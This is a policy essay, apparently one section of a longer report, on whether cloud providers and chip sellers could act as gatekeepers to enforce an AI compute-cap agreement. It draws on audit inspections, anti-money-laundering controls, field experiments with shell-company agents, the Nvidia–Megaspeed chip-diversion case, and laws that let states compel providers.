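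The steep fall in 2025 may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The combined rate for the first four firms in the table fell from 20% to 8%, while earlier trends suggested 14% to 17%. The odds of so large a fall by chance are about 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement, but not this one. Audit firms can also contest draft findings in private.

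EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The evidence that the regulator has become more lenient is circumstantial, and BDO's rate was already falling steeply under the previous board. But outsiders cannot tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become more lenient. The parties to an AI agreement would have the same problem judging one another's regulators, so they would need to see the inspectors' working papers or send their own inspectors.

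Hiring a private checker does not solve this. Eckstein and Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, studied the law and accounting firms that companies pay to design compliance programs and investigate failures. These advisers want to look strict to prosecutors and lenient to the managers who hire them. They rarely face lawsuits when a program fails, because plaintiffs must show bad faith and usually cannot get the internal documents that would prove it. A cloud provider that chose its own compliance auditor could likewise pay for a lenient review and use it as an excuse if violations came to light. It would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and bill the provider.

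### Thousands of requests for anonymous companies

The best experiment on customer checks tested company-formation agents, the firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these agents to establish who really owns a company. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as customers to test whether agents do this. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary published by the governance research network EGAP, reports that the team invented 21 customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 agents in 180 countries. Every email asked for an anonymous company.

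*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2015) describes two parallel experiments, one on 1,793 agents in 177 countries and the other on 1,722 in the United States. The researchers emailed the agents and assigned the wording of each email at random, so that differences in the replies would be due to the wording. The basic version came from a consultant in a low-risk country. Other versions offered to pay extra, mentioned the law, or gave the sender a background that suggested corruption or terrorism.

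Agents did not ask for proper identification, such as a notarized copy of a passport, in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Offering to pay extra reduced compliance, much as Coffee's theory would predict. Agents replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but were also less likely to follow the rules with them.

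*Does International Law Matter?*, by Baradaran, Findley and colleagues, reports a lower share of agents willing to violate international law, roughly one in seven. If agents decided independently, a launderer who wrote to ten of them would still have a 79% chance of finding at least one who was willing.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) used data on 1,639 agents in 176 countries and found that agents in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries. Agents in tax havens were also more compliant than those in the OECD. The likely reason is supervision. Tax havens had faced years of foreign pressure to license and inspect their agents, whereas most American states required almost nothing of theirs. EGAP's summary also concludes that compliance seems to depend critically on how vigilantly governments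 regulate and audit agents.

The researchers never formed the companies, so an agent that asked for no identity documents by email might have demanded a passport later. An agent also has less reason to be careful with a stranger's small request than a cloud provider has with a $41 million contract. Even so, the method would suit a regulator placing test orders for compute. If a provider skipped its identity check half the time, ten test orders would have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once.

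### Reports, seizures and TD Bank

Banks check their customers far more thoroughly than these agents did. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, estimated in 2023 that financial institutions worldwide spend $206 billion a year complying with financial-crime rules.

Governments nevertheless recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seize less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the money criminals launder through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities permanently confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Both estimates depend on rough guesses about how much criminals earn.

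Ronald Pol, a policy researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover from criminals. Defenders of the controls reply that seizures are the wrong measure because they leave out the crimes that controls prevent. Suppose criminals would earn $100 billion a year without controls, but give up a fifth of it with controls because it would be too hard to launder. If the police seized $800 million of the remaining $80 billion, the seizure rate would be only 1%, but the controls would have prevented $20 billion of crime, 25 times what the police seized.

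The defenders are right about the measure, but that does not prove there is much deterrence. The price of laundering is an indirect test, since criminals should have to pay more if banks are hard to get past. American officials have reported that Chinese laundering networks charge drug traffickers as little as 1% or 2%, which suggests the barrier is low. The price is an imperfect guide, because these networks also profit by selling the dollars to Chinese customers who want to avoid limits on moving money abroad.

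The same dispute would arise over an AI agreement. If providers stopped only two illegal runs in a year, that could mean few developers had tried or most had succeeded. A regulator could learn more from what violators pay for chips. If they could rent them without being questioned at close to the normal price, the duty on providers would be having little effect.

Large penalties have not made every bank careful. In October 2024 TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. TD agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, including a $1.3 billion Treasury penalty. Over more than six years, its automatic monitoring had missed $18.3 trillion of transactions, or 92% of the total volume. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one launderer gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. Prosecutors found that executives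 had held the compliance budget flat while the bank's profits and risks grew.

TD's $3.1 billion penalty was roughly 40% of its 2023 profit, and a regulator also capped the size of its American retail business. But the penalty came after a long delay, and a manager who expects to change jobs within a few years has little reason to spend money now to avoid a fine in year seven.

Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* recommends banks as a model for chip companies. It argues that large banks often have thousands of compliance staff because they know that failure brings massive fines, whereas chip companies have put profit first. The essay is right that the threat of fines has made banks spend and hire, but there is much less evidence that the compliance spending has reduced crime.

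### Needless reports and abandoned customers

A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a criminal transaction, but filing an unnecessary report costs it almost nothing. If a report costs $500 to prepare and the fine for missing a real case is $1 million, the bank saves money on average by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being criminal. The economist Előd Takáts compared this over-reporting to crying wolf, because the useful reports get lost among the others.

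The US Treasury's financial intelligence unit has about 300 employees, so 4.6 million reports is about 15,000 per employee. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, banks said that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of their reports. This figure understates the reports' value, since investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Takáts suggested charging banks a small fee for each report, which would make them more selective.

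A compute regulator could avoid much of this by requiring reports based on how much compute an account uses rather than on suspicion. The world's roughly 16 million working H100-equivalents can perform about 2 × 10^29 operations a year at 40% utilization. If providers reported every account that passed 10^24 operations in a year, there could be at most 200,000 reports a year, and far fewer in practice because large developers use many times that amount. If providers also had to report anything that looked suspicious, they would have the same reason as banks to report too much.

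Banks also protect themselves by dropping whole classes of customers, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told some 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, was a main way for Somalis abroad to send money to relatives at home. Between 2011 and 2018, banks worldwide ended about a fifth of their arrangements for making foreign payments for one another.

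The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that banks drop customers mainly because those customers are unprofitable, and that compliance costs are one reason they are. A customer check that costs $50,000 could likewise make small compute customers not worth keeping. Dropping customers can also make violations harder to find. People who lose their bank may send cash by courier, and developers turned away by large providers may go to small ones that hardly check at all.

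### When nobody complains

Large technology companies have responded inconsistently when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted them to police app developers. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Bendix and MacKay, 2022) traces how Apple and Facebook responded over ten years. Both ignored the FTC at first.

Some developers on Apple's app store made free games in which children could spend real money without realizing it. One child spent $2,600 in a pet hotel game. In 2012 the FTC told app stores to do more to warn parents, but Apple did not act, and within ten months the share of children's games with such purchases rose from 11% to 30%. Apple began explaining the charges in 2013, after parents complained, newspapers covered the story and customers brought a class action. The FTC then made Apple pay customers $32.5 million and put it under a 20-year order. Apple has policed these purchases carefully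 since.

Facebook did little to carry out the FTC's 2012 order on outside developers until newspapers exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair in 2018. In 2019 the agency fined Facebook $5 billion and required a yearly independent audit.

Bendix and MacKay attribute the difference to what the public could see. Parents found the charges on their credit-card bills, but Facebook's users had no way to know that their data had leaked. Two companies are a small sample, and Apple's paying customers were also suing it. But visibility fits the facts better than the strength of the legal duty does, since Apple gave in to public pressure before it was under an order and Facebook neglected an order it already had.

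An illegal training run is more like Facebook's leaks than Apple's charges, because nobody gets an unexpected bill and both the developer and the provider profit. The regulator would have to create its own ways to detect such runs, such as automatic usage reports, test orders and rewards for employees who come forward. Bendix and MacKay thought it too early to say whether independent audits would be enough for Facebook.

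### Fewer suppliers, larger orders and no inspectors

Cloud providers and chip sellers would have much the same incentives as auditors and banks, but differences in their markets make supervision easier in some respects and harder in others.

The United States has more than 4,000 banks, while five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. A regulator could station inspectors permanently at all five, as American regulators do at the largest banks. But if the five held equal shares and one neglected its monitoring as TD did, about 14% of the world's AI compute would go unmonitored.

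The harshest penalties are also hard to use when there are few suppliers. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant audit firms from five to four. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, but they settled for $456 million instead of going to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three firms. A government that ran its own services on a cloud provider's machines would have a similar reason not to shut the provider down.

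Large orders of compute are much easier to notice than criminal payments. Such a payment can cross several borders in a day and looks like millions of legitimate ones, but 9,600 accelerators cost $288 million, draw at least 12 megawatts and have to run for 90 days. A provider has few customers of that size, so it can investigate each of them.

Compute has no tradition of supervision, whereas federal examiners have inspected American banks since the 1860s and auditors have licenses and written standards. Even with examiners, banks were slow to accept new duties. Congress required them to report large cash transactions in 1970, but many paid little attention until 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transfers. Other banks then came forward to admit similar failures. An AI agreement could not wait 15 years for providers to take their duties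 seriously. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling sixfold a year, it would drop by a factor of more than 200 within three years.

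## The record so far with diverted AI chips

US export controls have provided a direct test of chip vendors as gatekeepers since October 2022, whereas banks and auditors are only analogies. Under these controls, a seller has to work out who will end up using the chips, as it would under an AI agreement.

### How many chips leak

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide partly because there was no official count, so the researchers drew on press reports of smuggling. The low end would fill one cluster of 9,600 chips, the size used in the earlier example, and the median would fill 14.

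In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, that is 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at that pace. The annual estimate is close to the think tank's median, but both figures depend on the deals that journalists and traders happened to see.

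The evidence for 2026 comes mainly from court cases. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations, charged over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". If that means at least $2 billion, and a chip costs about $45,000, the cases cover at least 44,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server. Court cases cover only what investigators caught, so they are weak evidence of the total number of diverted chips.

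Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. This was generally legal until the November 2026 rule on data centers, so there have been few seizures or prosecutions. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

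Most of the public evidence on remote rental is about individual contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, which hold about 2,400 chips, and that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Together that is about 4,700 chips. The true total could exceed 100,000 if the big Southeast Asian providers rent mainly to Chinese customers, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. The new rule may produce the first systematic count, because existing data centers above its threshold now need licenses too.

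### Megaspeed

The most closely watched case is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company on Nvidia's "no sell" list. *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) calls it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Since 2023 Megaspeed has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 accelerators (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). The number of accelerators nearly equals the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China in 2024. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any of its chips, and the company denies the allegations.

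The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for diversion turned up suspicious activity. Singapore opened a separate inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. A joint statement by two US departments did not include the inspection's findings.

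Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company's own staff had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion, though some equipment was still in boxes. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some boxes.

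Bloomberg has questioned how thorough these checks were. According to its findings, relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. The shortfall is more than a third of Megaspeed's reported total. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

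In August 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce agents on the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. This account comes from the New York Times, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

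The joint statement confirms that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, but doesn't mention Teter's emails. The emails may not have caused the transfer, since criminal cases normally go to the Justice Department at some point. Still, the case shows how easily a supplier's access to senior officials can cast doubt on an investigation. A regulator enforcing an AI agreement could reduce that doubt by requiring suppliers to put all contact about an open case on the record.

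Huang had a conflict of interest because of an undisclosed personal relationship with Megaspeed's chief executive, who left that company in August 2025. He resigned from Nvidia in mid-November 2026 after acknowledging the relationship, and the board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump intervened.

The same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six companies it regards as affiliates to the US Entity List. American companies now need a license to sell to them, which officials usually refuse. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), four departments had wanted the listing for months, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "commerce has the pen".

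Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). On December 3, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Singapore's investigation continues, according to Wong's *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026), and Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory.

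### When the sales stopped

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place, except for parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department allowed. But Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. That is almost twice the number of chips in the earlier example, and GB300s are much more powerful than H100s.

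Nvidia has also given different accounts of the ban. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Around August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about its former chief executive. Huang told the Senate that the reason was the unopened boxes.

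The ban's June date is well supported, because both US departments have confirmed it, but it is weak evidence that chips stopped arriving. Server makers and distributors may have delivered chips they had already bought from Nvidia, so both the ban and the November imports could be real. Nvidia could settle this by publishing the GB300s' serial numbers and shipping dates.

Nvidia's private refusal to supply Megaspeed bound only Nvidia. For another 17 months, until the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, American server makers could still supply it as long as the sale was otherwise legal. When Senator Mike Rounds asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about the refusal, Huang said he did not know the details. Under an AI agreement, a seller that refuses a large customer should have to tell the regulator at once, and the regulator should warn the other sellers.

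### What Huang said he believed

Huang testified before two House committees on December 1, 2026, and the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or was going to.

CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Huang used to say he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. On December 1 he told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. By December 3 he was saying only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict this last statement. Huang also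 dropped an assurance that he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export laws, though the company repeated that claim after the hearing.

The word "customer" also narrows the statement. Nvidia sells mostly to companies that build servers, and Huang told Senator Andy Kim that the people who rent the finished machines are "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Read literally, his statement would still be true if Nvidia had sold chips to an honest server maker while suspecting that company's buyer.

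If liability requires knowledge in the everyday sense, Huang's statement would be close to a full defense, if true, because a company that did not believe its customer was smuggling did not know it either. But Huang was giving his own belief about what a large company believed, and American courts generally treat what employees learn on the job as the company's knowledge. If a sales manager knew that a buyer was shipping servers to Shenzhen, Nvidia could be liable even if Huang was sincere.

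Knowledge under export-control law includes being aware that diversion is highly probable, so the statement does not rule out knowledge. A seller could think there was a 70% chance that a buyer was diverting chips and still truthfully say it never believed the buyer was doing so. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican who questioned Huang on December 1, accused him of "willful blindness", which the legal definition also covers. To assess that accusation, which is not a legal finding, a court would need to know what Nvidia's staff saw in the sales records and on their visits, and what they chose not to look at.

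Under a **negligence** standard, Nvidia's belief would matter only if a careful seller would have shared it. Megaspeed had Chinese origins and became one of Nvidia's bigger customers within a few years, which would justify a closer look but does not prove anything. Spending $20 million to check who used the hardware would have added about 0.4% to the $4.7 billion Megaspeed reportedly spent. A judge would probably ask why the count of partner sales was 50,000 short. Nvidia could reply that it visited the sites and stopped selling once Megaspeed resisted an inspection.

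Under strict liability, Nvidia's beliefs would not excuse a violation, but it is unclear whether Nvidia committed one. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located. If Megaspeed had such a parent, Nvidia's unlicensed sales to it were violations. If Megaspeed had no such parent and later moved the chips itself, the sales might have been legal. Existing strict liability covers an exporter's own shipments, so it would not automatically make Nvidia liable for a customer's smuggling.

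Under a rule that set a fixed procedure, a regulator would check whether Nvidia recorded the beneficial owner, confirmed that the chips arrived and reconciled its count with those of its partners. What Nvidia believed would not matter. On Bloomberg's account, Nvidia would have failed the last of these checks.

An AI agreement that punished sellers only for what they believed would be very hard to enforce against a company that was careful about what it wrote down. The export-control definition is better. A duty to count chips and identify their owners would be better still, because an inspector could check whether the seller had complied.

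### Penalties beside sales

The largest export penalties so far have gone to companies that knew who their customers were or could easily have found out. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, admitted to 56 violations involving a Chinese military university on the US Entity List. The university bought under an alias, the Central South CAD Center. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, Cadence had reason to know that equipment for the Center was on the university's campus and that the Center and the university shared staff. When Cadence eventually froze the account, it agreed to assign the contracts to Phytium, a company linked to the university.

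Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, kept supplying a Chinese company after the US added that company to the Entity List in 2020. It sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China without applying for the required license. The German manufacturer Bosch reported its own unlicensed sales of sensors and car software to Huawei. Seagate, which had sold hard drives to Huawei, received the Bureau's largest penalty in 2023.

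In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), including a co-founder. They alleged a conspiracy involving about $2.5 billion of servers, which a Southeast Asian company bought and partly sent on to China. They said the group had set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. They did not charge Supermicro itself in that indictment.

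| Company | Sales at issue | Penalty on the company | Penalty as a share of those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence (2025) | $45 million | About $140 million, including forfeiture | 310% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Supermicro (2026 charges) | $2.5 billion alleged | None in that case | 0% |

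Applied Materials paid the maximum legal penalty, but that was under 1% of its annual revenue of about $28 billion. Cadence's settlement was about 3% of its annual revenue. Companies also face consequences that the table leaves out, such as audits, lost reputation and the risk of losing their export privileges. The compliance staff and senior managers responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied Materials.

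Whether a civil penalty of twice the sale deters a company depends on its profit margin and its chance of getting caught. Nvidia keeps roughly 70% of its revenue after production costs. If it knowingly made an illegal sale of $100 million, it would gain about $70 million and risk a $200 million penalty, so the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the chance of detection was above 35%. A distributor with a 5% margin would gain $5 million, so any chance above 2.5% would be enough. At the penalty rates that Seagate and Bosch paid, a company with Nvidia's margin would still profit even if it were certain to be caught.

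This suggests that a fine based on the value of the sale is better suited to resellers than to chip designers. An AI agreement could instead base a designer's fine on its profit, multiplied to account for undetected violations. The law could keep a discount for companies that report their own violations, as Bosch did, since otherwise few would come forward.

The Commerce and Justice departments said monetary export penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it is unclear what they were measuring. Seagate's $300 million penalty came under that administration, so eighteen times the Biden-era total would be more than $5.4 billion. The table's three penalties after 2023 total less than a tenth of that.

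### Poor incentives or too little information

Weak screening may mean that sellers lack a reason to look closely at profitable customers, or that they look and still cannot see where the chips go. Larger fines would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

There is good evidence that Nvidia had weak incentives to prevent diversion. It stopped selling to Megaspeed, a customer of about two years, the month after Commerce investigators asked for its records. It waited almost a year after announcing its chip-locating software to tell overseas neoclouds to use it. It created a board committee on export controls and two senior compliance posts only once the scandal was under way. Political pressure had grown by then, while the technology had changed little.

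In the cases against Cadence and Applied Materials, neither company needed better tracking to discover its customer's identity. But these cases are not a fair sample. Prosecutors and regulators can most easily prove a violation when emails and account names show what the seller knew, so sellers that were honestly deceived rarely appear in penalty cases.

Huang gave the other explanation. He told senators that smugglers were obtaining computers containing Nvidia's chips after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Some facts support him. The US government has investigated Megaspeed since 2024, with legal powers and foreign help that Nvidia lacks, and has yet to announce a charge. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, a visitor could have counted the machines in a warehouse without realizing that some were fakes.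 The government also left Megaspeed off the Entity List for 17 months after Nvidia had banned it.

However, a seller can refuse a customer because the numbers don't add up, without the proof a prosecutor would need. Huang says Nvidia did so over a few boxes it could not open. Nvidia could also have learned some of what it did not know. Few server makers could do without its products, so it can require them to report who buys its chips, as it now reportedly requires neoclouds to name their customers.

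Large buyers are easier for a vendor to track than small ones. If smugglers bought 140,000 chips in lots of 100, they would need 1,400 purchases spread over many distributors, and Nvidia could reasonably say it had no way to follow them all. Megaspeed reportedly bought almost as many by itself. A full inventory of its chips would cost very little compared with the sales, so the lack of one is more likely due to poor incentives. A seller's duty to investigate could therefore grow with a buyer's total purchases, including those through resellers. For small lots, regulators would need to rely more on distributors, customs officers and checks on the chips themselves.

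## When the host state controls the provider

US officials investigating diverted chips wanted sellers to turn suspicious buyers away, but gatekeeper liability is much weaker when the government with power over a supplier wants the violation. Suppose a ministry secretly orders the 90-day run on 9,600 H100s, three times over the cap, and has a cloud provider on its own territory host it. The order would make the breach the state's own act, but the other parties to the agreement would first have to find out about it.

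No such case has arisen under an AI agreement. The closest evidence comes from surveillance and defense-supply laws, the American ban on TikTok, and banks that handled sanctioned trade.

### Owning, compelling, protecting and depending

A state may own a provider, have legal power to compel it, protect it by not enforcing the rules, or depend on it too much to punish it.

Ownership is the easiest of these to see, but it is a poor guide to what a state can make a provider do. Norway's government owns just over half of Telenor, a telephone company that used to run a network in Myanmar. After the military coup there in February 2021, Myanmar's generals had power over that network and its staff. Telenor announced that it could no longer publish the orders it received from the authorities, and it later sold the business, citing pressure to switch on interception equipment.

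In the Gulf, the owner and the host state are often the same. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain in 2025. The chairman of G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is also the country's national security adviser. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed each company to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. That is enough computing power for about nine clusters like the one in the example.

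Either government could probably order its company to host a secret run. But American companies help build and operate some of the largest sites, so a false report might have to get past their staff too. Microsoft, a private American company, also has data centers in the Emirates, but the local authorities have the same physical power over its buildings as over G42's.

Legal power to compel is therefore a better test than ownership. A provider is state-compellable if its host state can order it to serve a customer, keep silent or report falsely, whether or not the state owns it.

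A state can also protect a provider without giving it any orders, by choosing not to enforce the law against it. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The penalty was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million American users. The ban took effect in January 2025, but President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data, helped restore the service within a day. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for almost four weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they faced no liability. In later letters the government "irrevocably" gave up its claims against the companies, though a future administration might dispute that. The gatekeeper liability lost most of its force once the president opposed it.

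A government's dependence on a provider can have a similar effect. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of senior American officials on Microsoft's servers. A government review board blamed avoidable mistakes by the company, but agencies kept buying its services, which they could not easily replace.

A provider can still report honestly to outsiders if the state only protects it or depends on it. If the regulator ignored the provider's report of the ministry's run, an international body that received a copy could act on it. But a provider that the state can compel might never send the report. It is also hard for outsiders to prove that a state is protecting a provider, as the dispute over the stalled Megaspeed inquiry shows.

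### What the laws let a state order

China's intelligence law covers every company in the country. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets they learn. The current version has been valid since April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018). The counterespionage law more specifically requires telecommunications and internet companies to give "necessary support and assistance" to espionage investigations, in the translation in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023).

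Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018 a Chinese law firm representing the equipment maker Huawei told American regulators that China's intelligence law did not let officials order a company to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a company could realistically refuse. Clarke's point matters more for an AI agreement, because a provider that cannot challenge an order in an independent court gains little from a narrow reading of the law.

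China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. An AI agreement could arrange that approval in advance, since the law takes treaties into account, but Chinese officials would still decide whether to honor a particular request.

The best-known American power comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government secretly direct communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Since 2024 the definition of such a company has been broad enough to cover many data-center operators. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the section expired on June 12, 2026, but that directives already in effect remain binding. A special court can still enforce them,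 and providers that obey are still immune from lawsuits. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and that senior Democrats hope to renew the law before the new Congress meets.

Section 702 covers surveillance, so the ministry could not use it to order a training run. The Defense Production Act is a more plausible basis. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), the act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts that promote the national defense ahead of other business, and allocate services and facilities. An order for 90 days on 9,600 chips would look much like an ordinary defense purchase. The rules let a supplier reject an order if the customer will not accept its regular terms of sale, so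 a cloud provider whose standard contract forbade runs over the cap could argue that it was entitled to refuse.

The Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. That date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) and became law in September. A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That limit would be modest because the president could declare the emergency.

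British ministers can give telecommunications operators notices under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A national security notice can require an operator to provide services or facilities to help an intelligence agency. A technical capability notice can require it to keep its systems open to lawful interception. A judge must approve each notice, and the operator may not reveal the notice's existence without permission. In February 2025, after press reports that it had received a notice about encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users without confirming the reports.

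| Power | What the state can order | Secrecy | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Intelligence Law | Support and cooperation with intelligence work | Duty to keep secrets | In force |
| US Section 702 directives | Help with surveillance of foreigners abroad | Duty to protect the operation's secrecy | Section repealed, existing directives binding until March 2027 |
| US Defense Production Act | Acceptance and priority of defense orders | Only if the government classifies the order | In force until December 11 |
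| UK national security and technical capability notices | Services for intelligence agencies, and technical changes | Ban on revealing the notice | In force |

None of these laws openly authorizes an order to lie, but a duty of silence can have the same result. Suppose an AI agreement required every provider to certify each month that it had reported all its accounts above 10^24 operations. A provider ordered to keep one of those accounts secret could not sign honestly, and refusing to sign would reveal that something was wrong. American technology companies have regularly stated that they had received no secret orders, then dropped the statement when they could no longer make it. American courts have largely not decided whether the government can force a company to keep making such a statement after it becomes false. In a country without independent courts, the provider would probably sign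 the false certification.

### When the violator sets the penalty

Gatekeeper liability assumes that whoever sets the provider's penalty wants to stop the violation. A state that ordered the violation can reduce the penalty to zero before or after the run.

The Defense Production Act does this in advance. Section 707 protects a company from damages and penalties for anything it does to comply with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that this protection survived when most of the act lapsed in September 2025. If the US government used the act to order a run that exceeded the cap, the provider might be immune from the fine under the US statute implementing the agreement, unless Congress had written an exception.

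Congress can also cancel liability afterward, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped the National Security Agency monitor some Americans' international communications. The monitoring began in October 2001, without court orders. After the New York Times exposed the program in December 2005, customers filed about 40 lawsuits. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the leading case against AT&T. Two years later Congress told courts to dismiss such cases if the attorney general certified that the president had authorized the help and officials had told the company it was lawful. It also barred states from investigating the companies. The judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2012.

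Qwest, a smaller telephone company, reportedly refused to hand over customers' calling records because it doubted the request was legal, but it gained no legal advantage over AT&T. A provider that knows what happened in 2008 has less reason to refuse the next request, since it can expect the state to protect companies that cooperate.

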